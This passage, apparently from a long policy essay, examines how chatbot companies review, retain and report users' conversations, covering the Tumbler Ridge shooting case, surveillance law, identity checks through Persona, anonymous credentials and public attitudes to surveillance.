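Christakis found a good deal of opacity but no "landscape of abuse". Only Google's Gemini prominently warned users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The others mostly left this to help pages and policies. Providers say that people review "some" chats but rarely specify how those chats are selected. Even when users opt out of training, providers generally keep the right to use their conversations for safety purposes. Christakis studied what companies disclose and did not audit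 what they do, so a company with a vague policy may still be handling chats carefully. Publishing precise retention periods doesn't guarantee that a company keeps to them, but it gives outsiders a specific commitment to hold the company to.

Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a British study in which 76 per cent of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, 45 per cent thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

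Canadian regulators have considered whether uninformed users agreed to one use of their chats. The federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated how OpenAI trained the two models that powered ChatGPT in 2023. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators interviewed employees and tested the chatbot in a laboratory over several months.

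According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), Canadian privacy regulators accepted that training on users' conversations served an appropriate purpose and that its benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk. But the federal, British Columbian and Albertan offices found that OpenAI had needed express consent for this training and had not obtained it. Many users probably did not know that their chats might be used to train a model or that human trainers might read them. Quebec's regulator thought that OpenAI had properly informed account holders but not people who used the free website without an account, and that the law required training to be off by default. The regulators also found that OpenAI had released the models before finalising a formal policy on how long to keep personal information.

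This is close to Simmons's distinction between showing that a practice is worth having and showing that someone has agreed to it. The investigation did not cover safety review or police referrals, but a user who did not know that trainers might read a chat presumably did not expect a safety team to read it either.

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised changes, including telling people without an account, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them. The federal office then considered the complaint conditionally resolved, partly because the public now knows more about how companies train AI. Quebec still considered the consent problem unresolved. The federal office's reasoning is realistic, but it can excuse companies for a practice that people expect partly because companies carried on with it without asking.

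### A billion users and a thousand threats

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and one in a million is planning an attack. That makes 1,000 dangerous users. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of them flags 990 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags another 999,999 people. The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is therefore

990 ÷ (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001,

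or about one in a thousand. The classifier makes few mistakes per person, but harmless people outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that nearly all the flags are mistakes.

Real classifiers probably do worse, partly because people send many messages. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, a person who sent 1,000 harmless messages in a year would have a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Flagging only 0.1 per cent of harmless users a year would require an error rate per message about a thousand times lower.

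Human reviewers can remove many of the false flags because they can often see that a user is writing a crime novel, playing a game or studying for a nursing exam. Reviewing a million flags at five minutes each would take about 46 people working full time for a year, which is affordable. If they recognised 90 per cent of the real threats that reached them and wrongly passed on only 1 per cent of the harmless users, the police would hear about 891 dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones. That is far better than the one dangerous person in a thousand before review, but it still means eleven harmless people for each dangerous one, and some of the harmless people would be in a mental health crisis when the police arrived.

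Reviewers can't do anything about the 10 dangerous users the classifier missed, and in this example they wrongly clear another 99. Reviewers also see mostly the same text as the classifier. Someone who fantasises about violence and someone who is planning it may type the same words, and a reviewer can't check whether the user owns a gun or has made threats at school. The police sometimes can, which is an argument for referring more cases, but only if they have time to check some 11,000 reports properly.

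Human review can't undo the intrusion because it is part of it. Strangers have read something written by each of a million harmless people so that the company could avoid reporting most of them. If the company also keeps flagged conversations longer than others, most of the conversations it keeps longest will belong to people who did nothing wrong.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister for AI that staff had reviewed the account and banned it. They did not contact the police because they did not see "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises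 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that it had flagged and closed the account. Global News (2026) quoted the AI minister, Evan Solomon, as "deeply disturbed" by reports that nobody had told the police in time. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Solomon met OpenAI's senior staff on 24 February and afterwards said he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures.

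O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria "several months ago" with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The new criteria accounted for users who might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under these criteria. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

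If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, it could have rechecked accounts it had recently banned for violence and might have found this one. Solomon said afterwards that OpenAI would review old flagged cases under the new standard, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this. Such a review is possible only if the company still has the conversations, so it gives companies a safety reason to keep them for a long time, which privacy advocates object to.

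Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities. Survivors and witnesses are also suing, and the suits allege negligence. That September, *Mother Jones* reported that the two accounts contained long violent fantasies. Its reporter says OpenAI has not answered his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The suits' allegations remain unproven, and nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

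British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened a separate investigation and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI was therefore resisting inspection by a public body responsible for such checks, while asking users to trust a review they cannot see. It may have good legal grounds, but the dispute won't make outsiders more confident in its process.

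OpenAI and Altman also tried to keep the chat logs secret in the American lawsuits. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected their blanket request and ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the order holds back conversations about weapons and explosives. Corley reasoned that much of the material was already public and that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The province itself opposed secrecy. Her reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the user is dead and anyone else she described to ChatGPT may not know that they appear in the logs.

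### Complaints about watching and complaints about silence

OpenAI published its description of the review process in August 2025, two months after it had banned the Tumbler Ridge account without telling the police. The public did not yet know about that account, and the journalist Noor Al-Sibai wrote in *Futurism* that people were "incensed" to learn that the company was scanning chats and might report users to the police. The disclosure came in the middle of a long post about mental health, which probably made it look as if the company had hoped users would not notice. Six months later, politicians and the victims' families were angry that OpenAI had not reported the account.

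The two complaints came partly from different people, and one person could consistently hold both, objecting to a company scanning everyone's conversations while also thinking that a company which has read a threat must act on it. A company that faces both complaints can reduce its exposure by looking less, since it cannot fail to report what it never saw. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, the legal scholar de Mello Barreto (2025) warns that laws requiring AI companies to report dangerous use, but not to search for it, could have this effect. Some companies might choose not to look, or move to designs that prevent them from looking.

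Canadian politicians divided along similar lines. The Logic, a business publication, quoted a Conservative who said Canadians should not have to give up civil liberties, particularly on speech, to be safe online. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, complained that technology companies were not doing enough about the information they hold. Neither position settles where the threshold for calling the police should be. Poll results on reporting users depend heavily on how the question is worded.

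Tumbler Ridge is also weaker evidence about the threshold than it first appears. The classifier worked, and the reviewers recognised a serious violation. If anything failed, it was the judgement that the danger was not imminent. Assessing that rule would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned in 2025 and how many of their owners went on to hurt anybody, and O'Leary's letter contains neither number. If the shooter's account was one of ten thousand similar accounts and none of the other owners hurt anybody, the looser criteria will lead OpenAI to report many people to the police who would never have been violent.

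A proposal by Christakis shows how hard it is to satisfy both complaints. He wants providers to offer a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as mental health, with no training or advertising, short retention, and human access only in exceptional cases that an auditor can check. This would protect the conversations that people most want to keep private, but those conversations can also contain warning signs. Corley noted that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with mental health problems. Sealed Mode would still allow narrow exceptions for safety, and deciding how narrow they should be would reopen the dispute about thresholds.

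### American law on reading and reporting chats

OpenAI's own criteria, which it has since changed, determined whether the police would hear about the account, and no American law clearly specified what those criteria should be. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 limits when companies can access or disclose their users' communications. de Mello Barreto lists the exceptions that AI companies can use. A company may look at communications if the user has consented, in the ordinary course of business, or if it needs to protect its own rights and property. It must hand over material when the authorities present a valid warrant or order, and it may volunteer material to the police if it reasonably believes that somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

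Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, though critics often question whether that is enough. Scanning for abuse probably fits the business exceptions even without consent. Referral to the police fits the emergency exception best. OpenAI's old requirement of an "imminent" threat closely resembled that exception. The newer, looser criteria cover users who "may" pose a potential risk of imminent violence, so a referral might be harder to defend as a response to immediate danger. All these exceptions permit disclosure but do not clearly require it.

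The Act may not cover chatbots at all. Congress wrote it in 1986 with companies that carry or store messages between people in mind, whereas a chatbot company arguably receives the message itself. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which is part of the 1986 law, applies to ChatGPT. That ruling was limited to the company's argument in one case and did not decide the question for every chatbot. If other courts go further and hold that the law does not cover chatbots, companies will no longer need its exceptions to disclose conversations, and users will lose the limits it puts on disclosure.

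If the state required the monitoring, the Fourth Amendment would matter more. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a mobile phone's location history, declining to extend its 1979 ruling on dialled numbers. De Mello Barreto applies the considerations in the 2018 ruling to chatbots: how revealing the data are, how much ground they cover and whether people can avoid producing them. Chats are at least as revealing as a person's movements. It is harder to argue that people can't avoid producing them, because people still choose what to type, though that may change as office software builds chatbots in.

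De Mello Barreto nevertheless thinks that a limited duty to monitor could protect privacy better than the present arrangement, in which each company interprets the exceptions for itself. Software would scan only for a short list of catastrophic uses, such as building biological weapons. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government, and the police could not use what they received to pursue lesser crimes. An independent board would watch for function creep. Such a scheme would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account unless the list included shootings, and every addition to the list would cause more harmless people to be flagged.

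### Stored conversations as evidence

Once a company keeps conversations, a court can require it to keep them longer. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI's use of its articles infringed copyright. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in the case, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced its articles, and feared that users who had obtained articles through the chatbot would erase the evidence.

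The order covered chats that users had already deleted, and temporary chats that OpenAI had told users it would delete within 30 days. It did not cover enterprise customers, or businesses whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing, which left no data to preserve. Large customers were therefore better protected than ordinary users. Wang rejected one user's objection that the order amounted to mass surveillance. She had a point, since nobody was searching the logs for misconduct, but people who pressed "delete" had reason to think they had revoked their consent.

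OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025, though it had to keep the logs it had already saved. Wang then ordered the company to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were unrelated to the case. Removing names protects privacy less than it might with other records, because people describe their jobs, towns and illnesses in the text.

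The users in that sample were not parties to the copyright dispute between the two companies, and the lawyers received their chats for a purpose unrelated to safety. Conversations can also be used against the person who wrote them. After someone vandalised 17 cars on a college campus in Missouri in August 2025, the police evidence included an alleged confession to ChatGPT, Cuthbertson reported in the *Independent*. That crime was far less serious than the imminent threats to life that OpenAI gave as its reason for referring users to the police, though few people would object to solving it. A person who confides in a chatbot also lacks the protection that covers a conversation with a lawyer.

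### Studying conversations in aggregate

Even when companies suspect nobody of misuse, they need to know how people use their models in order to write sensible rules. In 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a less intrusive way to study this. Their system, Clio, uses Claude to summarize the topic and other features of each conversation. Software then groups conversations with similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and an automated check removes descriptions that might still identify someone. Staff normally see each group's description and size without opening the conversations.

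When the researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Run on a million real conversations, it showed that programming was the most common use of Claude. It also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers, which had flagged job seekers working on their CVs and people playing Dungeons & Dragons. A company can use such findings to reduce false flags without having a reviewer read every flagged conversation.

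Clio still requires users to trust Anthropic. The company keeps the original conversations, which a court could order it to hand over or a thief could steal, and a model still reads them. The privacy protection depends largely on Claude following instructions, and a description that names nobody can still embarrass a small group. Staff can also trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it, as they did when Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, which it then removed. Because Clio discards small groups to protect individuals, it will normally miss a lone user planning an attack. A company can find such a user only by examining individual conversations.

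## Identity checks for AI users

The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around OpenAI's ban by opening a second account. A company that linked every account to a passport would have a better chance of keeping a banned person out. Companies also want to know how old users are, so they can treat children differently, and whether someone who asks for help with hacking works in security. None of these purposes strictly requires the user's name, but companies usually have someone collect it.

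### From guessing an age to vetting a specialist

OpenAI began to roll out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they gave, how long the account has existed, when they are active and how they use it. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, or its prediction is uncertain, the account gets a teenager's settings, which restrict content such as violent or romantic role play. The policy therefore deliberately restricts adults whose age the model can't predict confidently. If the model misjudged 2 per cent of 500 million adults, 10 million people would have to accept a teenager's settings or prove their age.

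Users who want to prove their age do so through Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Software can only roughly estimate age from a selfie. In 2024 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even the best programs were wrong by about three years on average, so a 20-year-old may well need to show an ID.

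For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the details and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a live selfie, so that a printed photograph won't pass. The software converts the face on the document and the face in the selfie into two sets of measurements, called templates, and accepts the user if the templates are similar enough. A match is good evidence that the person holding the phone is the person on the document, but it doesn't show what that person intends or who will be using the account next month.

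OpenAI introduced checks on organisations in April 2025 for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models in their own software. The stated aim was to reduce unsafe use. Singh (2025) reported that one person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under the current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI can require a company's legal name, address, registration number, official documents and intended use of the models, and may compare these with public registers. Some products also require an individual to show an ID and perhaps take a selfie. Applicants who fail keep their existing access, but OpenAI will not explain the decision and nobody can override it manually. Tyler's Chicago interviewees wanted above all to be heard by the police and the courts, and OpenAI's process is close to the opposite of that.

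The strictest checks are for Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that lets security specialists use models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan, and forbids them to pass their access on to customers. Individuals also go through ID and know-your-customer checks and an assessment of signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 2026 they have also needed a physical security key, so that a thief with a stolen password cannot use a vetted person's account.

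Vetting only these people is easier to defend as proportionate than vetting everyone, but it can still go wrong. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak access from the affected accounts and apologised to their owners, who had to apply again.

### What Persona keeps and what the AI company sees

OpenAI uses Persona to check users' ages. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age, but not the ID or selfie, which Persona deletes within seven days. Anthropic also uses Persona, which holds the images. Anthropic does not copy them, but its staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, though its help page gives no number of days.

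OpenAI's page on organisation checks gives no retention period either. Blaze News, a conservative outlet, reports that Persona's founder, Rick Song, said Persona's maximum is three years and OpenAI's policy is one year. That doesn't fit the seven-day rule, so he may have been talking about a different kind of check or an older policy.

Storing users' conversations with one company and their passport data with another protects users fairly well against theft, since a thief who breaks into one company gets only one of the two. It protects them much less against a court or the police, who can order each company to hand over its data and then combine the two sets.

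### Whom Anthropic asks for ID

Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. The company's summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, says that it may ask people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to confirm their age or identity, and that the changes do not apply to business plans. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described the requirement more narrowly to journalists, saying that it covers a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal.

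The written terms allow more checks than the spokesperson described. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users might see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". Users accept the written terms, not the spokesperson's description of them, so Anthropic could check many more people without seeking new consent. The people it asks now are not very free to refuse, because they may lose their accounts. Many of them have probably done nothing wrong, if Anthropic's flags resemble those in the example of a billion users.

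A check can also reveal facts unrelated to the flag. In June, the same Anthropic page listed reasons for banning a user after verification, including being under 18 and opening an account from an unsupported location.

A passport also shows nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no way of checking users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, and it switched both models off for everybody. The government mostly dropped the restrictions about three weeks later.

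The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the identity policy was unrelated to the order. The marketing news site PPC Land dates the policy to 8 June, four days before the order, which would support his claim. But if Anthropic had already checked every user's passport, it could have obeyed the order by using a check meant for appeals to exclude only foreigners.

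### Objections from users

Most of the recorded complaints come from forums and social media, where people who don't mind a check have little reason to post. The complaints show what worries some users, but not how common those worries are. One developer on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, expected a contractor to go bankrupt or get hacked and the biometric data to end up at auction. Another, in *We need to talk about org verification*, suspected that the real aim of verification was to hold back competitors and pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had not slowed down.

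A leaked face template is worse than a leaked password because nobody can change their face. Illinois law penalises companies that collect such data without proper consent by $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook settled a case under it for $650 million in 2021. AI companies mainly respond that they collect little data and leave the images with a specialist, Persona, which has also drawn complaints. Persona's backers include Founders Fund, the investment firm led by Peter Thiel, which has also invested in Anthropic. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies.

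In February 2026, security researchers found some of Persona's code exposed on a public server. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* reports that there were 2,456 files, which described 269 possible checks. The software could also compare faces with watchlists. Harris (2026) replied for Persona in *Post-incident review* that the company had taken the site down within an hour of learning of the report and that no customer data had leaked. Song said that OpenAI does not use Persona's biometrics for watchlists. The files don't show that anyone ran such checks on AI users. But people who take a selfie to prove their age can't see which of the 269 checks the client has switched on, so they have to rely on what the company tells them.

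Identity checks can also exclude people who lack accepted documents. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many others have only an expired card. Neither company's identity check accepts temporary paper IDs, student cards or mobile driving licences, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI can fairly reply that people who fail usually lose only some features, since ChatGPT still works with a teenager's settings, but that reply holds only while the unverified version remains useful.

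Checks also end anonymity for people who have lawful reasons to want it, such as a teacher asking about her own drinking or an employee wondering whether to report his boss. Anthropic promises not to train models on identity data or use it for marketing, and to disclose it to outsiders only when the law requires. That promise does not protect a dissident whose identity is sought through a legal demand. Attackers can download an open model instead, so the checks may deter cautious users more than dangerous ones.

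### British age checks and the Discord leak

Some checks on AI users are becoming compulsory. New child-safety laws in California extend age checks to AI chatbots (McConvey, 2026, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*). Britain's Online Safety Act has required age checks on other services since 25 July 2025. Sites that carry pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must use "highly effective" methods to keep children away from it. Adults therefore have to show an ID, scan their face or let a bank or phone company confirm their age.

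Many people tried to avoid the checks. Proton, which sells software that can make a user appear to be in another country, said hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400 per cent when the rules began. A petition to repeal the Act passed half a million signatures. Yet a YouGov poll taken within days of the rules starting found roughly seven in ten adults supported the checks. The poll is a better measure of public acceptance than the petition, because petitioners select themselves, but it was taken too early to capture the effect of a leak.

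In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders might have obtained images of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users worldwide. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord called the incident "not a breach of Discord" but of a contractor, 5CA. The contractor denied that anyone had hacked its systems. Users had given their IDs to Discord, and probably few had heard of 5CA.

The images came largely from people who had appealed against a decision about their age. An automated check can delete an ID within minutes, but a person has to review an appeal, so copies pile up in a support system. AI companies have the same weakness. Anthropic describes its own check as part of an appeals process, and keeping records for staff to review makes them worth stealing.

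The British government kept the law after the leak. In February 2026, Discord announced that it would give every account teenagers' settings unless the user verified their age. It chose Persona to run the checks, then dropped the company after users objected. People may continue to support age checks in principle while refusing to trust a particular company with their documents, which fits Easton's distinction between support for policies and support for institutions.

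### Britain's digital ID plan

In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced a free digital ID for British citizens and legal residents, to be compulsory by 2029 for anyone proving their right to work. The government said the aim was to make illegal work harder. A petition against it gathered almost three million signatures. Representative polling by the research group More in Common also found that support for digital ID fell from 53 per cent in June to 31 per cent after the announcement.

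In January 2026 the government dropped its plan to require workers to have the new ID. Employers would still have to check workers' status digitally, but workers could use other documents, such as a passport. Britain had made a similar reversal before. A Labour government passed an identity card law in 2006, and the next government repealed it in 2010 and destroyed the register.

The June respondents had approved of a general idea, but by October it had become a compulsory scheme meant to help control immigration, proposed by an unpopular government that had not put it in its manifesto. We can't tell from the polls how much each of these factors affected support, but the results suggest that AI companies should put little weight on surveys in which people approve of "verification" without being told who will run it or what happens to those who refuse. In Switzerland's referendums on electronic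 identity, voters at least had a specific law to judge.

### Half a century of bank checks

Know-your-customer rules for banks have lasted much longer, and Egan and Heim took them as a model for cloud companies. The rules grew out of the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records on their customers and report large cash transactions, mainly to catch tax evaders and organised criminals. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 and has never raised it. That sum was then worth about $80,000 in today's money, so inflation has brought in many more customers without a vote. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records. Since 1996 banks have filed suspicious activity reports in roughly their present form, and the law forbids them to tell the customer.

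The American public has had one good chance to object to customer checks by banks. In December 1998, regulators proposed that banks profile each customer's normal transactions and watch for departures from them. One regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and the plan was withdrawn within months. A few weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which required banks to verify the identity of everyone who opens an account. Governments of both parties have kept that rule.

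American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 financial year. It is hard to say how much crime these reports uncover. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had spent about $2.4 billion in a year and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, 4 per cent of reports led to any follow-up from the authorities. If that rate applied to all 640,000 reports, there would have been 25,600 follow-ups, at about $94,000 each.

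The true cost per useful report may be much lower, because banks have an interest in making the rules look wasteful and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The American tax authority's criminal investigators say more than four-fifths of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve someone named in a bank's report. But with more than 25 million reports a year, many business owners will be named in one anyway. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that, worldwide, the rules cost businesses over a hundred times what the authorities recover and affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal money. His estimate leaves out crimes that the checks deter, which nobody has measured well.

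The survival of the banking rules is poor evidence that people consent to them. Customers can't refuse and keep a bank account, and only about 4 per cent of American households live without one. Few customers know how often banks report people, and the secrecy rule keeps them from finding out. Lack of choice probably explains most of the compliance, and habit explains the rest, just as Hume thought habit led people to accept usurpers. The rules also survived a scandal in 2020, when journalists published stories based on more than 2,000 leaked reports. The outrage was mostly about banks that had moved dirty money anyway, so it led to calls for stricter checks. If chatbots become as hard to avoid as banks, identity checks for AI could also last, whether or not anyone shows that they work.

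### Proving an age without giving a name

In the 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum proposed that people could prove facts about themselves without identifying themselves. In a modern version, called an anonymous credential, an issuer such as a passport office checks someone's papers once and digitally signs a set of attributes, including the date of birth and a secret number stored only on the person's phone. To request proof of age, a chatbot company sends a random challenge, and the phone responds with a mathematical proof that it holds a validly signed credential with a date of birth at least 18 years ago. The company checks the proof against the issuer's public key and learns who the issuer was and that the user is an adult, but not the user's name or birthday.

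The phone makes a fresh proof each time, so two visits look unrelated even if the company and the issuer compare records. Simpler digital IDs, which only hide some fields, show the same signature at every visit, so the visits can be linked. A group of cryptographers warned the European Commission about this problem in 2024, when it was designing the digital wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026. A professional body could also sign the attribute "vetted security researcher", so that OpenAI would know the applicant's standing without holding their passport.

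A leak like Discord's would then expose no ID images, because the service would have none. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital IDs for its identity checks, so their users cannot yet benefit. People without papers would gain little, since the issuer needs documents to examine. A teenager could still borrow a parent's phone to pass a check. The user's internet address, payment card or conversation might also reveal their name. And if checks become easy, more websites will probably demand them, including some with no good reason to.

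Complete anonymity would also let a banned user come straight back. The usual remedy is to have the phone compute a tag from its secret number and the name of the service:

tag = *f*(*k*, service)

The function *f* always gives the same tag for the same person at the same service, and unrelated tags at different services. The company can ban a tag without knowing whose it is. *Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, proposes something similar to stop one person from running thousands of accounts. The drawback is that a company can again link all of a user's visits to it, though still without a name.

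The tag does not help against someone who spreads a dangerous project over several chatbots, because the same person looks like a different user to each company. Designers can add a way for a court, or two institutions acting together, to recover the user's name, but then every user has to trust whoever holds that power. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a tag could have exposed the shooter's second account as soon as she opened it, provided she used her own credential. The check still would not have given OpenAI a name to pass to the police.

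## What makes people accept surveillance

Broad public support for monitoring can fade within months, as it did for Britain's digital ID. Surveys and experiments partly explain why, but most of them deal with terrorism or COVID-19, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. They also measure public acceptance, not normative legitimacy.

### Threat and trust in government

The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed about 1,400 Americans in the two months after mid-November 2001. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver 2004) reports that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. People who trusted the government less were less willing to give up liberties, however threatened they felt.

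Davis gives the sizes of these effects in a later book, *Negative Liberty*. Each question made people choose between a liberty and a security measure, with no middle option. The share who chose security was 35 per cent on wiretapping, 54 per cent on national identity cards, and 72 per cent on treating people as guilty by association. Across eight such questions, Davis's model predicts that people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government would choose the liberty 67 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 50 per cent for people who felt threatened and always trusted it.

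The effect of feeling threatened depended on trust in the government. Among people with little trust, the very worried and the unworried gave much the same answers, so a warning about AI-designed pathogens might win over mainly those who already trust whoever is proposing the monitoring. African Americans, whom the police and the FBI had often watched, chose the liberty option 67 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for white respondents.

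The survey shows that fear, trust and acceptance go together, but it can't show which causes which. People who like security measures may simply be readier to say they trust the government. Later evidence also suggests some caution, because opinion on surveillance hardly changed when trust fell by half. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the share of Americans who trusted their political authorities rose above 60 per cent after the attacks and fell to about 30 per cent by late 2004. Yet the share who chose the liberty on most of Davis's questions rose only from 61 to 65 per cent.

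### Targeted and general surveillance

In *Public support for state surveillance*, Ziller and Helbling (2021) report an experiment they ran in Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom in 2019. Everyone read that politicians wanted a system combining data from communications, video surveillance and facial recognition. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 18 versions of the text, which differed in whom the system would cover, how secure the data would be and whether there was a reminder of recent terrorist attacks. Random assignment allowed them to test whether these details affected support. Across all versions, between 54 and 60 per cent of people in each country supported the plan.

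Ziller and Helbling measured the effects in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 62 per cent of the others. Limiting the system to potential criminals raised support by 0.21 to 0.36, depending on the country. A reminder of terrorist attacks raised it by 0.26 to 0.48, and a warning from independent experts that the data were not secure lowered it by 0.19 to 0.37. A believable report of weak security could therefore undo much of the support gained from a reminder of terrorism.

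Saying that the system would cover the whole population made almost no difference to support compared with saying nothing about coverage, perhaps because people had already assumed it. Saying that it would cover "potential criminals" increased support, which is more troubling because a facial recognition system has to scan everyone to find them. Similarly, chatbot companies can truthfully say that their staff review only a small share of conversations, but the software that selects those conversations checks far more. Support is not well informed if it depends on people hearing about the staff review but not the software.

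None of the versions clearly changed people's trust in government, apart from a small rise in Germany after the reminder of terrorism. This is somewhat reassuring for governments, but reading about a proposed system is much milder than learning that one has existed for years.

### Whether it works, and how far it intrudes

In 2014 the EU-funded SurPRISE project brought together nearly 2,000 people in nine European countries to consider surveillance technologies, including video cameras with automatic recognition, phone tracking, and deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic on its way to the recipient. Participants read about the technologies, discussed them in small groups and then voted. They tended to find a technology more acceptable if they thought it worked or if they trusted the security agencies, and less acceptable if they thought it intrusive. Deep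 packet inspection, the closest of these to reading people's chats, was generally the least accepted.

Many SurPRISE participants would not treat privacy and security as a trade-off. This makes sense, since an intrusive measure can also be useless, and then people give up privacy for nothing. Consistent with this, American survey data link a greater threat of terrorism to more support for counterterrorism policies only among people who believe the policies work. But people who support a technology may also convince themselves that it works, and votes at a meeting can't rule that out.

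In an experiment reported in *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands*, Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues (2025) asked 1,423 people to rate six scenarios each, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). In every scenario, the Dutch intelligence service had signs of a specific threat and was collecting data about it. The average rating was 5.2.

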